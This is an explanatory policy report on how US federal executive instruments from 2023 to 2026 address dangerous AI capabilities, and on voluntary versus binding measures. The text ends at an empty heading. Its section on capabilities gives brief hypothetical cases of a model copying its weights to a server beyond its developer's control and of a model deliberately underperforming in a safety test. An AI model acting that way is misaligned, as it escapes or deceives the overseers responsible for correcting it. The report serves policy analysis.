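# Dangerous AI capabilities in US federal executive instruments, and the choice between voluntary and binding measures

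## Executive instruments, whom they bind, and the capabilities at issue

Since 2023 the United States government has dealt with dangerous AI capabilities mostly through executive instruments, which are acts of the president or a federal agency that set policy without a new statute. Presidents Joe Biden and Donald Trump have used orders, memoranda, proposed rules, agreements with AI companies and, in 2026, export controls. A dangerous capability is something an AI model can do that could cause serious harm, such as breaking into other people's computers, whether or not anyone has used it that way.

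Executive instruments differ most in legal force. The government can legally enforce a binding instrument against the agency or company it addresses, but a company can decline a voluntary one without legal penalty. Most of the two presidents' actions on AI bind agencies and leave companies free to refuse, and whether that is enough remains in dispute.

### What an executive order can do

An executive order is a written instruction from the president, normally to federal officials. The Constitution does not mention such orders, and no statute gives the president a general power to issue them. *Executive Orders* (Richards, 2021), a Congressional Research Service guide, explains that lawyers nonetheless accept the practice, which goes back to George Washington. An order has legal effect only if it draws on a power the president already holds under Article II of the Constitution, such as command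 of the armed forces, or one that Congress has delegated by statute, so it cannot create a new power over companies.

In the leading case, from 1952, President Truman had ordered the Secretary of Commerce to seize most of the country's steel mills because a strike threatened production during the Korean War. The owners sued, and the Supreme Court struck the order down because neither a statute nor the Constitution authorised the seizure. Justice Robert Jackson's separate opinion has guided courts ever since. It held that a president's power is greatest when acting with the approval of Congress and weakest when acting against its will. When Congress is silent, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight". An order that forbade a company to publish an AI model, with no statute behind it, would be open to the same objection as the steel seizure. A president who wants to compel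 an AI company therefore needs an existing statute that authorises the order.

Instructing the government's own officials is much easier. According to an old House committee study reproduced by the Congressional Research Service (2001), executive orders "usually affect private individuals only indirectly". If a president orders that the Secretary of Commerce "shall require" something of AI companies, the order binds the secretary, but the companies have no obligation until the secretary acts under a statute. They can then challenge the agency in court under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, although the Supreme Court has held that they cannot use that act against the president directly.

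The word "binding" is easy to misread in these instruments. In June 2026 Trump signed *Executive Order 14409* (2026), which told the Department of Homeland Security to issue "Binding Operational Directives" on cyber defence. Those directives bind civilian federal agencies, not the companies that build AI models.

Executive orders are also easy to undo. Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the main AI order of his presidency, on 30 October 2023, and Trump rescinded it on 20 January 2025. Any president may rescind a predecessor's orders, which is why the Congressional Research Service, in *Executive Orders and Presidential Transitions*, judged policies made by order less likely to last than policies made in other ways. Congress can protect an order by writing it into statute.

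Presidents also issue memoranda and proclamations. Richards found that these differ from executive orders in title but not clearly in substance. In practice, they can differ in whether they must be published, which matters for AI. The government must publish most executive orders in the Federal Register, its official journal. Orders that affect only agencies are exempt, and a president may be able to avoid publication by giving a directive another name. Outsiders can then have trouble learning what officials have been told to do.

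### The three statutes used to reach companies

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, at the start of the Korean War. It lets the president pay industry to expand production, demand information about industrial capacity, and make companies accept defence contracts and put them ahead of other work. It also lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements among companies and protects some of these agreements from antitrust law, as Neenan and Nicastro noted in *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (2023).

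The International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977 gives the president wide control over economic transactions with foreign parties after declaring a national emergency over a threat from abroad. Presidents can meet this condition fairly easily. Casey, Rennack and Elsea, in *The International Emergency Economic Powers Act* (2024), counted 69 emergencies declared under the act by January 2024, with 39 still in effect. When Biden used the act in 2023 to seek reports on foreign customers who train large AI models on American cloud computers, he relied on an emergency over hacking declared in 2015.

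The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 lets the Commerce Department require a licence before listed technology goes to a foreign country or a foreign national, even one working in the United States. The department can use this power without a declared emergency, and the power has no expiry date. A company with foreign staff and foreign customers may find it hard to comply with such a restriction without withdrawing a product from everyone.

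The Defense Production Act, by contrast, needs repeated renewal. Its main powers were due to lapse in September 2025, and Congress has since moved the date at least three times. The latest extension, in the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), lasts only until 11 December 2026. It was part of a stopgap funding bill that became law in September, as GovCon Wire reported in *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*. The Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists a few provisions that never expire, but the power to demand information, the part most useful for AI reporting, is not among them. Congress can renew the act retroactively after a lapse, as it did when it revived the act ten months after it expired in October 1990. But a reporting duty based on this act depends on Congress as well as on the president.

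### From promises to prohibitions

Presidents and agencies can choose among instruments that range from voluntary to legally binding. The softest is a public commitment, like the promises leading AI companies made at the White House in July 2023. Such a commitment binds nobody in law, but a company that refuses to join risks bad publicity and may lose some official goodwill.

A testing agreement is more definite, because it gives named officials access to a model. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the Commerce Department's standards agency, made such agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to test major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service observed in *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) that the agreements did not include every leading developer or provide for public disclosure of the tests. A company takes on only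 the terms it accepts, and it faces no penalty for not signing.

When a president orders an agency to write guidance, the order binds the agency, but companies may ignore the guidance. In *Executive Order 14110* (2023), Biden gave the Commerce Department 270 days to produce guidelines for developing AI safely and for red-team testing, which means structured attempts to find a system's flaws or harmful abilities. Guidance can later become binding. Biden also told agencies to work towards making some AI security guidelines mandatory for operators of critical infrastructure, such as power and water systems.

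Purchasing conditions bind the agencies that buy AI and reach companies through their contracts. In July 2025 Trump signed "Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government", one of three orders that the law firm Arnold & Porter described in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025). According to *White House Releases AI Action Plan* (2025), by the law firm Skadden, the accompanying plan would have agencies buy only frontier models, the most advanced general ones, that reflect "objective truth". A developer that will not meet a purchasing condition loses the federal sale but can still sell to everyone else, which is a small loss for a company with little government business.

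A reporting duty binds the company itself. Executive Order 14110 created one under the Defense Production Act for developers of the most powerful models. That act punishes a wilful refusal to supply information with a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for a large AI company, but the prison term might deter its executives. A company that files its reports has met the duty and may release its model, however alarming their contents.

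The strictest instrument in use is an export control directed at one company. In June 2026 the administration required Anthropic to suspend access to a model with advanced cyber capabilities. A wilful violation of the Export Control Reform Act is punishable by a fine of up to $1 million and, for an individual, up to 20 years in prison. The Commerce Department can also revoke a violator's right to export.

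Companies probably face more pressure than the legal penalties alone impose. A developer that has watched the government shut off a competitor's model may treat the next voluntary request almost as an order. The Congressional Research Service suggested that Congress look at how the Anthropic suspension affects companies' compliance with the voluntary system. If companies cooperate because they fear binding measures, high participation is only weak evidence that a voluntary system works on its own.

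### The capabilities

Seven capabilities recur in official texts and in the debate around them. The illustrations here are hypothetical.

- CBRN uplift is help that makes chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons easier to obtain or make. A model might coach someone with no laboratory training through growing a dangerous virus, working out from each description of a failed attempt what went wrong.
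- Offensive cyber capability is the ability to find software flaws and exploit them, increasingly without human help. Given only a hospital's web address, a model might find an unpatched server, write code to break into it and reach the patient records.
- Persuasion is the ability to change people's beliefs or behaviour through conversation or generated content. A chatbot might talk thousands of people out of voting, with arguments fitted to each person's worries.
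- Autonomy is the ability to pursue long tasks without human direction. Someone might tell a model to earn money online and leave it for a month, during which it sets up a shop, writes the products and deals with the customers.
- Self-replication is the ability of a model to copy itself to other computers and keep running there. A model might copy its own weights, the learned numbers that make it up, to a rented server and start a second version that its developer cannot switch off.
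- Evasion of oversight is behaviour by which a model hides from or escapes human control. A model might deliberately do badly in a safety test, so that its developer wrongly judges it harmless.
- Automated AI research is AI doing the work of developing better AI. A model might design training experiments, run them overnight and use the results to build its successor, faster than human reviewers can follow.

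CBRN uplift causes harm when used by someone who wants a weapon, whereas self-replication and evasion of oversight could cause harm without a malicious user. Autonomy is useful in ordinary products, and most customers would pay for more of it. It becomes dangerous chiefly by removing the need for a skilled human at each step of something harmful. Automated AI research is even less directly tied to any particular harm, but the worry is that it could lead to all the other capabilities sooner than anyone had planned for.

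### Capability, use and content

Biden's 2023 executive order classified models by what they could do, whether or not anyone had used them that way. Its category of "dual-use foundation model" covered general models that perform very well at seriously dangerous tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. A model stayed in the category even if its developer had added safeguards to block dangerous requests. This rule makes sense if safeguards can fail or a thief can remove them, but it also puts models from careful and careless developers in the same category.

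Executive Order 14409 treats the capabilities of AI models separately from the ways people use them. In section 3, Trump told officials to measure what models can do in cyber operations. In section 4, he told the Attorney General to prioritize prosecuting anyone who uses AI to break into computers. Laws against such uses already bind everyone, but prosecutors generally act after the damage is done. Officials who want to act earlier have to assess capabilities, and for that they need reliable tests.

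Content is what a model produces, such as a false news story, a biased answer or a faked photograph. The 2025 "objective truth" condition concerns content, so a model could satisfy it and still be able to design a nerve agent. Government rules on content also readily raise free-speech issues under the First Amendment. Persuasion is hard to classify because a persuasive model does its harm through speech. A single misleading article is content, but the ability to reliably influence large numbers of people is a capability. It is harder to design a test that separates the two than one that checks whether a model can break into a server.

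### Four questions for every instrument

Instruments as different as a White House pledge and an export control need a common measure. Four questions supply one:

1. Does the instrument name the capability?
2. Does it require or arrange a test for it?
3. Must anyone report the results?
4. Can officials use it to stop a release?

Naming a dangerous capability comes first, because officials have little reason to build a test for something their instructions leave out. It also matters whether the government tests the model itself or relies on the developer's tests. Reports may go to an agency in confidence or to the public, and outsiders can check the conclusions only if the report is public. Stopping a release includes delaying it or forcing a company to withdraw a model already in use.

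Executive instruments that provide for testing AI models do not always give officials the power to block them. Executive Order 14110 named several capabilities and required companies to report test results, but it gave officials no power to block a model. In Executive Order 14409, Trump arranged classified government tests of cyber capability and offered developers voluntary early government review, but the order stated that the relevant section authorised no mandatory licensing. An export control, by contrast, can take a model off the market without any published test.

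## The company commitments of July 2023

On 21 July 2023 President Biden announced that seven companies had agreed to voluntary commitments on AI safety. They were Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined on 12 September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability. The commitments contain an early federal mention of AI models copying themselves.

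### How the White House obtained them

The process began on 4 May 2023, when Vice President Kamala Harris and other senior officials met the chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Google. According to the White House (2023) readout, President Biden dropped by and told them they were responsible for making sure their products were safe before release. The evening before, in the White House's *Background Press Call on New Artificial Intelligence Announcements* (2023), a reporter had asked whether the administration trusted the companies to do that, given the history of social media. An official replied that the technology would "demand responsible behavior from all parties" and that the meeting would cover how companies planned to fulfil their pledges, but did not say that the administration trusted them.

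Officials then told the executives to come back within a month with ideas for rules, according to *The Man Behind Biden's Sweeping AI Order*, a 2023 profile of Bruce Reed, the White House deputy chief of staff. Reed's office worked with the companies to draft a document they could accept. Ben Buchanan, Biden's special adviser on AI, gave a similar account on the Washington AI Network podcast in 2024.

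The companies helped to write their own obligations, and the terms reflect this. A lawyer at the firm Kelley Drye pointed out in *Those AI Commitments from the Tech Companies Aren't Just Voluntary* (2023) that the companies had agreed only to what they wanted, and had apparently promised nothing about the data they use to train models.

### The capabilities on the list

The full text, the White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023), contains eight commitments. In the first, the companies promised red-team testing by their own staff and outside experts "for all major public releases of new models within scope", with "significant attention" to five subjects.

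The first subject is "bio, chemical, and radiological risks", such as the ways in which AI can "lower barriers to entry for weapons development, design, acquisition, or use". The list omits nuclear weapons without explanation, so it covers only three of the four parts of CBRN uplift.

The next item is cyber capabilities, including the ways in which AI can aid "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use". Only this item has the caveat that such capabilities could also be useful for defence and "might be appropriate to include in a system". A company could therefore find that its model was good at breaking into computers and openly keep that ability in the product.

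The third item covers "system interaction and tool use", including a model's ability to control physical systems. Tool use means connecting a model to other software, such as a web browser, so that it can act as well as write. This item is the closest on the list to autonomy, but a model can use many tools while a person directs every step, and the companies did not promise to measure how long a model could work alone.

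The fourth item reads in full, "The capacity for models to make copies of themselves or 'self-replicate'". It does not mention whether a copy could reach another computer and keep running there. It also specifies no test, so one company might give a model access to its own weights and a rented server to see whether it could start a second copy, while another might just ask the model to describe the steps. Both companies could fairly say that they had paid attention to self-replication.

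Little suggests that self-replication was a priority for senior officials. The fact sheet for the July announcement, preserved in the AI policy archive AGORA as *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), mentions biosecurity and cybersecurity as examples of what the testing would guard against, but not self-replication. Biden did not mention it in the White House's *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence* (2023) either. In Axios' *Zients says Biden will push for more AI authority* (2023), Jeff Zients, the White House chief of staff, listed the main dangers as biosecurity, cyberattacks, scams, privacy and discrimination.

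The last subject on the list is "societal risks, such as bias and discrimination", which are harms rather than capabilities. The list does not include evasion of oversight or automated AI research. In a separate commitment, the companies agreed to work towards sharing information about "dangerous or emergent capabilities" and attempts to get around safeguards. That could include a model that hides from its developer, but *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* (2023), Shaun Ee and Joe O'Brien's post on the blog of the research organisation GovAI, took the attempts to be those of malicious users.

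### Watermarks, but no test for persuasion

The red-teaming list does not include persuasion. The companies addressed deception in a separate commitment to label content. They promised to develop provenance systems, which record where content came from, or watermarks, which are signals embedded in the content, or both. The label would identify the service or model that made the content but would not have to identify the user. The companies also promised to build tools that let people check whether a given item came from their systems.

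The detailed version of this promise covers only audio and visual content, although the fact sheet refers loosely to "content" and Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* (2023) described the promise as applying to text too. Ee and O'Brien noted that AI-written disinformation campaigns therefore remained a concern. They could not tell whether text was left out for political reasons or because it is difficult to watermark. The companies also exempted audio and visual content that people can easily recognise as artificial, such as the default voices of AI assistants.

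Officials did worry about deception. Two days before the announcement, Arati Prabhakar, the president's science adviser, listed risks to truth, trust and democracy first among four categories of AI risk in the Aspen Security Forum's *The Promise and Peril of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). But a watermark only shows that a machine made something, not that a chatbot is unusually good at changing people's minds, and chatbots mostly work in text. A company could have kept all of these commitments without measuring how persuasive its model was.

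### Which models, and for how long

In July the companies limited their model-specific promises to models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". They listed GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2, Titan and the image generator DALL-E 2 as examples of that frontier, so the promises did not cover the models the public was already using. They did not define "overall more powerful" by any test score or amount of computing, so each company was left to judge its own models.

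It is also unclear whether the "current" frontier meant the frontier in July 2023 or the frontier at the date of each new release. On the first reading, the commitments covered every later model that was better than GPT-4. On the second, a company slightly behind its rivals could have released a very capable model without testing it. The named examples favour the first reading.

For the companies that signed in September, the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023) instead covered models more powerful than each company's own "current most advanced model". This was an improvement for firms that were not building the most powerful general models, because under the July wording they could have signed and had nothing to test.

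The list of capabilities stayed the same, but the September companies promised to attend to them only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case". The maker of an image generator can reasonably skip testing for self-replication. But a company has to decide whether a capability is relevant before testing for it, and unexpected capabilities are among the most important to find.

Both groups said they intended the commitments to last "until regulations covering substantially the same issues come into force". If no such regulations arrive, the commitments continue indefinitely, at least on paper. But because the companies stated only an intention, they have some room to change their minds.

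### What the companies would do with the results

The companies promised to publish a report with every significant new model in scope, covering its safety evaluations, adversarial testing results, important limitations, and effects on fairness and bias. They could leave out findings on dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose. That exception is sensible, since a detailed account of how a model helped design a pathogen could help an attacker. But each company decides what to withhold, and none promised to show it to the government.

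By June 2024, Buchanan said, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were publishing lengthy reports with their major releases. When his interviewer asked whether companies sent the reports to the White House first, he said no, because the companies had made their commitments to the public as well as to the president, and everyone could hold them to account.

The companies also agreed to join or set up a forum for sharing safety practices. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI launched one, the Frontier Model Forum, five days after the announcement. Amazon, Meta and Inflection were not among its founders.

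No company promised to hold back a model because of what the tests found. Ee and O'Brien observed that the commitments did not specify how red-teaming would affect release decisions, or even whether senior managers had to see the results first. Companies did not need outside approval before releasing a model, and they had to report risks but not eliminate them, as Bloomberg Government's *Biden Vows to Stay 'Vigilant' on AI as Firms Unveil Safeguards* (2023) put it.

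The testing promise also applied only to public releases, so it did not require a company to test a powerful model kept for its own staff, although self-replication could be dangerous before any customer had access. The companies did agree to protect the weights of unreleased models against theft by limiting which employees could reach them and watching for insider threats. The commitments set no rule for when a company could publish weights on purpose, as Meta had already done with some of its most advanced models.

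### What would follow a breach

The commitments include no penalty, no auditor and no procedure for complaints. The Associated Press's *Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Other Tech Companies Agree to AI Safeguards* (2023) reported on the day of the announcement that some commitments called for outside oversight without specifying who would audit the technology or hold the companies accountable. Zients said in NPR's *The White House and big tech companies release commitments on managing AI* (2023) that the government would use "every lever" it had to enforce the commitments, but that legislation was necessary. NPR found no exact outline of those levers.

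The White House commitments may have been legally enforceable. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, can act against companies that break promises to consumers, even voluntary ones, and states have similar powers. The law firm Kelley Drye argued that the FTC's power extended to the commitments. The FTC had already brought many cases against companies that falsely claimed to follow a voluntary scheme for protecting European data. The firm considered the promises to test for the listed risks and to report a model's capabilities definite enough to enforce immediately, while promises to "develop" or "prioritize" something gave companies more leeway.

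The argument is plausible, but FTC enforcement would be a weak deterrent. The FTC would have to show that a company had misled consumers, which is difficult when the promise is to give a subject "significant attention". It would normally act only after the model was in use. A company that publicly withdrew from the commitments would probably escape liability for its later conduct, because it would no longer be misleading anyone. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo told NPR (2024) the following May that there could be no fines or criminal penalties unless Congress acted.

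### Why the administration began with promises

Officials most often gave speed as their reason for seeking voluntary commitments. Zients told Axios that the lesson of social media was that "we've got to move fast — we cannot chase this technology". Bloomberg Law's *AI Firms Plan New Privacy Commitments Soon, White House Says* (2023) had reported in June that the voluntary effort arose partly from concern that regulation would be too slow. According to the profile of Reed, when critics called the commitments toothless, officials replied that this was what they could get in a month.

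Officials also said they lacked legal authority. Zients wanted legislation to pay for expert staff, give regulators power over the companies and make the measures last. Buchanan later said the government could not compel companies to tell the public where their training data came from, and that Congress would have to decide what it could compel.

This explains the lack of penalties and licences better than it explains the lack of any binding duty. Biden already had the Defense Production Act, which he used three months later to require companies to report safety test results. The administration could have used it in July, although drafting an order would have taken longer than agreeing on promises with willing companies.

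At Aspen, Prabhakar said that nobody yet had the tools to know whether an AI model was "safe and effective", and that it was not yet clear what to do about the core technology. This is also a good reason to choose voluntary commitments over binding rules, though she did not offer it as one, because a regulator cannot easily enforce a safety standard that nobody knows how to measure. The lack of tools is less of an obstacle to a rule that companies must run the tests they have and hand over the results.

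The administration never presented the promises as sufficient. In the commitment document, the White House called them "only a first step in developing and enforcing binding obligations". Biden said managing the risks would require "some new laws, regulations, and oversight", and he promised executive action "in the weeks ahead". In August, Prabhakar explained in Fortune's *White House science adviser says new safeguards against A.I. risks will be...* (2023) that companies could not do the job alone because the market was "a constraint on how far these individual companies can go". In September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments a "bridge to government action".

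Axios warned that the commitments could become an excuse to delay tougher bills in Congress. The New York Times, in a story that the Honolulu Star-Advertiser ran as *7 tech firms agree to AI safeguards after pressure from White House* (2023), called the terms "largely the lowest common denominator" and thought that the companies hoped to forestall or shape regulation. The companies' motives were probably mixed, since Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said at the time that Microsoft also supported licensing for the most powerful models, which went well beyond what the White House had asked for.

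## Executive Order 14110 and the duty to report

Three months after the first companies made voluntary commitments at the White House, Biden legally required developers of the most powerful models to tell the government about dangerous capabilities. This requirement takes up one subsection of a very long order. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a nonprofit that promotes emerging technologies, counted 136 reports, guidance documents and other deliverables in the order, according to the House Committee on Oversight and Accountability's *White House Overreach on AI* (2024), the transcript of a March hearing. Nearly all of this work fell to federal agencies. The main exception is section 4.2, which contains the reporting requirement and depends on a definition in section 3.

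### What counts as a dual-use foundation model

In section 3(k), as the Federal Register printed it, a dual-use foundation model has to meet five conditions:

- It learned from broad data.
- It "generally uses self-supervision", which means learning by predicting missing pieces of the data, such as the next word, without human labels.
- It has at least tens of billions of parameters, or weights.
- People can apply it in a wide range of contexts.
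- It performs very well at tasks that seriously threaten security, the national economy, or public health or safety, or it "could be easily modified" to do so.

The first four conditions fit nearly every large chatbot of 2023 and exclude narrow systems, such as a program that only plays chess. The parameter condition sets no exact minimum, since "tens of billions" could start at ten billion or twenty billion. A model with seven billion parameters falls outside the category however dangerous it is, which looks like a mistake now that small models can do much of what only large ones could do in 2023.

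The last condition concerns danger, and Biden gave three examples. One is a model that makes it substantially easier for "non-experts" to design, make, acquire or use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. This example restored the mention of nuclear weapons that was missing from the July commitments. A model that helped only trained weapons scientists would not fit the example, although it might still meet the broader condition.

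The order's hacking example is a model that enables powerful attacks by automatically finding and exploiting software flaws, against "a wide range of potential targets". A model that only explains a well-known flaw to a student falls far short of that.

The remaining example is a model "permitting the evasion of human control or oversight through means of deception or obfuscation". The July commitments had not mentioned this capability. The wording most naturally describes a model that hides its own behaviour from the people in charge of it, but it could also fit a model that helps a person hide something.

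Biden introduced the examples with "such as by", so the list is open. A model that was extraordinarily good at persuasion or at copying itself could also qualify if it posed a serious enough risk. This let officials deal with unforeseen dangers but gave companies little guidance, and a prosecutor would have struggled to convict an executive for failing to recognise a danger that the order did not name.

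Safeguards do not exempt a model, so a chatbot that refuses every question about viruses still qualifies if the underlying model could answer them well. The words "easily modified" also cover abilities that a little extra training would bring out. Both rules matter most when a developer publishes a model's weights, since anyone can then retrain the model and remove its safeguards. Yet for models with public weights, section 4.6 required only a public consultation and a report to the president within 270 days.

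### What companies had to report

Section 4.2(a) gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days, until 28 January 2024, to require reports from companies developing "potential" dual-use foundation models or "demonstrating an intent to develop" them. The companies had to supply information "on an ongoing basis" about:

- their current and planned training of such models, and how they protected the training against sophisticated attackers;
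- who owned and held the model weights, and how the company guarded them;
- how the models performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done to meet safety objectives.

The duty to report planned training went well beyond the July commitments, because officials could learn of a model before it existed. Bloomberg Law's *Biden's AI Order Taps Cold War Crisis Powers for Tech Oversight* (2023) named OpenAI, Microsoft and Google among the companies that would have to report.

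Companies were to report the results of red-team testing based on guidance that NIST would write. Until that guidance was ready, they had to include the results of any red-team testing they had conducted on four subjects: help for non-state actors seeking biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, using software or tools to influence "real or virtual events", and whether a model could copy or spread itself.

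The interim duty covered tests that a company "has conducted" but did not require it to conduct any. A developer that had never checked whether its model could copy itself had nothing to report on that subject. The July commitments partly filled this gap, because the companies that signed them had promised to pay attention to self-replication in their testing. The order would then require those companies to report the results to the government. A developer that had not signed could have avoided both testing and reporting.

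### Influence on "real or virtual events"

The item on "real or virtual events" is the least clear in the interim list. It could refer to persuasion, since an election is a real event and "influence" is the usual word for a propaganda campaign.

The phrase more likely means tool use. The interim list follows the July commitments almost item by item, covering biological weapons, hacking, this phrase and self-replication in that order. In the July list, the item between hacking and self-replication was "system interaction and tool use", including the control of physical systems. Section 3(b) of the order also suggests this reading. It adopts a definition from an existing statute, under which an AI system makes predictions, recommendations or decisions "influencing real or virtual environments". Influencing an environment in that sense means affecting it, as a robot arm does. On this reading,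 a company would report whether its model, once connected to other software, could move money or open a valve.

The two readings overlap. A model that runs a thousand fake social media accounts to keep people from voting is using software to influence a real event, so a company that tested for this would probably have had to report the results. But a chatbot that changes someone's mind in an ordinary conversation uses no tools, so a company that measured this ability could reasonably have decided not to report the results.

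The July commitments, the definition and the interim list thus cover different sets of capabilities:

| Capability | July 2023 commitments | Definition in section 3(k) | Interim list in section 4.2(a) |
|---|---|---|---|
| CBRN uplift | All but nuclear | All four kinds | Biological only |
| Offensive cyber capability | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Persuasion | No | Not named | Probably only through tools |
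| Autonomy | In part, as tool use | Not named | In part, as tool use |
| Self-replication | Yes | Not named | Yes |
| Evasion of oversight | No | Yes | Not named |
| Automated AI research | No | Not named | Not named |

It is especially odd that Biden left evasion of oversight out of the results that companies had to report before NIST produced its guidance, because he considered it dangerous enough to help define the category. Until the guidance came out, a developer that caught its model deceiving testers could have argued that it did not have to tell anyone.

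### The model thresholds in numbers

Nobody can be sure what a model will be able to do before training it, so companies could not use the definition alone to decide whether a planned model was covered. Section 4.2(b) required the Commerce Secretary to set technical conditions for coverage. Until the secretary did so, the duty applied to any model whose training used more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, such as additions. For models trained primarily on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower.

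Engineers estimate the training total for a language model with a simple approximation:

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Tokens are the words and pieces of words that the model learns from. Processing a token takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust each parameter afterwards takes about four more.

OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, had 175 billion parameters and was trained on about 300 billion tokens. At six operations per parameter per token, its training took an estimated 3.15 × 10²³ operations. The law firm Morrison Foerster's client alert *The AI Executive Order* (2023) used nearly the same figure, 3.14 × 10²³, and calculated that the general reporting threshold was about 318 times higher.

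Training a hypothetical model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁶ operations, which is 20% above the reporting threshold. If its developer stopped at 16 trillion tokens, the total would be 9.6 × 10²⁵ and the reporting duty would not apply, although the model would probably be almost as capable. Morrison Foerster expected some companies to stay just under the thresholds, much as Nvidia had designed chips to fall just below an export limit.

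The firm also cited a Time report in which an administration official said that officials had set the threshold high enough to exclude the models of 2023 but low enough that it would probably cover the next generation of leading models. Companies therefore did not have to report on products already in use, and the government would not receive test results under the order for the most capable models then available to the public.

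The biological threshold fits badly with the definition. Morrison Foerster noticed that the thresholds apply to "any model", while the required reports concern only dual-use foundation models. The firm thought this was probably because any model over a threshold necessarily meets the definition. That is plausible for very large general models. But by the same approximation, training a model with 7 billion parameters on 2.5 trillion letters of DNA would take 1.05 × 10²³ operations, just over the biological threshold. This model would have too few parameters to meet the definition, would not be trained on broad data and would be useful only in biology. Either its developer owed no reports, which would defeat much of the purpose of the lower threshold, or the threshold overrode the definition.

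Computing power is a useful test because a company can calculate it in advance and an official can check it without knowing anything about virology. But it doesn't measure what a model can do, and developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Unless someone lowers the threshold, it therefore misses a growing number of dangerous models each year.

### How many chips make a reportable cluster

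Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a large enough computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power, even if they trained no models on it. A cluster counted as large enough if its machines were in a single data centre, were connected by a network faster than 100 gigabits per second, and had a combined theoretical maximum of 10²⁰ operations per second for training AI.

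Morrison Foerster estimated that a cluster would need about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100s, the leading AI chips of 2023, to reach the threshold of 10²⁰ operations per second. The firm used the chip's advertised rate of 1,979 trillion operations per second for 16-bit numbers. That rate assumes sparsity, a feature that skips some multiplications by zero and that most training does not use. Without sparsity, an H100 runs about half as fast, so the cluster would need roughly 100,000 chips. Nvidia's newer B200 performs about 2,250 trillion such operations per second without sparsity, so about 44,000 of them would reach the threshold. The order did not mention sparsity or the size of the numbers, so a company near the threshold could have chosen whichever calculation suited it.

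A cluster exactly at the reporting threshold would need 11.6 days (a million seconds) at its theoretical maximum speed to perform 10²⁶ operations. Real training might achieve 40% of that speed, so the work would take about a month. A cluster a quarter of the size could do the same work in four months, and its owner would have to report the model but not the cluster. An owner could also avoid reporting a cluster by dividing its chips between two data centres, since the threshold applied to each one separately.

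### Foreign customers of American clouds

Section 4.2(c) also told the Commerce Secretary to propose regulations requiring American cloud providers to report any foreign customer who used their services to train a large AI model with potential uses in "malicious cyber-enabled activity". Each report would identify the customer and the training run. Providers would also have to stop supplying foreign resellers that did not pass on the same information. Under section 4.2(d), the resellers would have to check customers' identities and keep records of their addresses, payments and internet connections.

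Offensive cyber capability is the only danger these provisions name, but the interim test again used computing power. It required both more than 10²⁶ operations in training and a cluster that met the 10²⁰ threshold. A foreign customer could therefore have avoided being reported by training on a smaller cluster for longer.

A legal commentary republished on Mondaq (2023) explained that the cloud provisions relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which earlier presidents had also used against hacking. These provisions had less immediate force than the developers' reporting duty, because the secretary had to "require" reports from developers but only to "propose" rules for cloud providers, and a proposed rule binds no company until the agency makes it final. The Commerce Department later proposed a separate rule to put the developers' reports on a regular schedule.

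### No power to stop a release

At the House hearing, Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, said the order treated AI services as "guilty until proven innocent". Jennifer Huddleston of the libertarian Cato Institute said developers would have to submit to "government-run red teaming", and worried they would need the government's permission to innovate.

Section 4.2 of Executive Order 14110 required developers to send reports to the government, but they did not have to wait for a reply, and no official could use the section to refuse or delay a release. The companies ran their own tests. They also had to describe what they had done to meet "safety objectives", but Morrison Foerster pointed out that the order did not specify any, so companies had no defined standard to meet.

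The reports might still have been useful, because an official who read that a new model could guide an amateur through making a biological weapon could have called the company, warned other agencies or looked for a statute that allowed stronger action. But Biden set out no procedure for these responses, and he did not require anyone to publish the reports, so outsiders could not have applied pressure.

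### Weapons tests at the Energy Department

Biden gave the job of government testing for weapons risks to the Department of Energy, whose laboratories design the country's nuclear weapons. Section 4.1(b) gave the department 270 days to develop a plan for tools to evaluate AI models. At a minimum, the tools had to assess whether a model's outputs could pose nuclear, biological, chemical, infrastructure or energy-security threats. They also had to be able to assess "near-term extrapolations" of what AI could do.

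This may explain why the interim list for companies mentioned only biological weapons. Much of what a tester would need to know about nuclear weapons is secret, and the Energy Department is better placed than a software company to judge whether a chatbot's answer is dangerous. But section 4.1(b) bound only the department, and only as far as its budget allowed. Developers did not have to submit their models, so even with an excellent test, the department would have needed a company's consent to use it on an unreleased model.

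Biden also tried to make weapons harder to build, even for someone with a model's help. A person with an AI-written plan for a virus may still need to order DNA from a commercial supplier. Section 4.4 called for a framework to encourage suppliers to screen their orders and customers. Agencies that fund biology research would then require the researchers to buy from suppliers that followed the framework. This puts no burden on AI developers, and it could help even against models the government does not know about.

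### A route to mandatory rules for infrastructure

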